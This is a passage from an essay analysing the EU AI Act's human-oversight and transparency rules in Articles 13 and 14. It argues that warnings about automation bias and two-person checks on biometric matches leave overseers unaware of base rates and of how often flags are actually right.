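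But people who are warned that a system makes mistakes still don't know how many of its flags are wrong. A clerk who has learned about automation bias may lower her estimate of the chance that a flag is true from 90% to 70%, when the right answer is 4.3%. The same warning could make her dismiss real frauds in a stream where 92% of flags are true.

Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is a second test, but how much it adds depends on whether the two people have different evidence, which the Act doesn't require. If both only compare the same two photographs, they may well make the same mistake.

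The Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to tell overseers the base rate or the predictive value. Under Article 13, suppliers must state a system's accuracy and how they measured it, but they can do this with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. They may not know how common real cases are where each customer will use the system. A regulator could argue that nobody can "correctly interpret" a flag without knowing how often such flags are right, in which case Article 14 would indirectly require the predictive value. Unless a regulator takes that view, a hospital could probably comply by training its staff about automation bias without telling them whether one flag in two is right or one in twenty.
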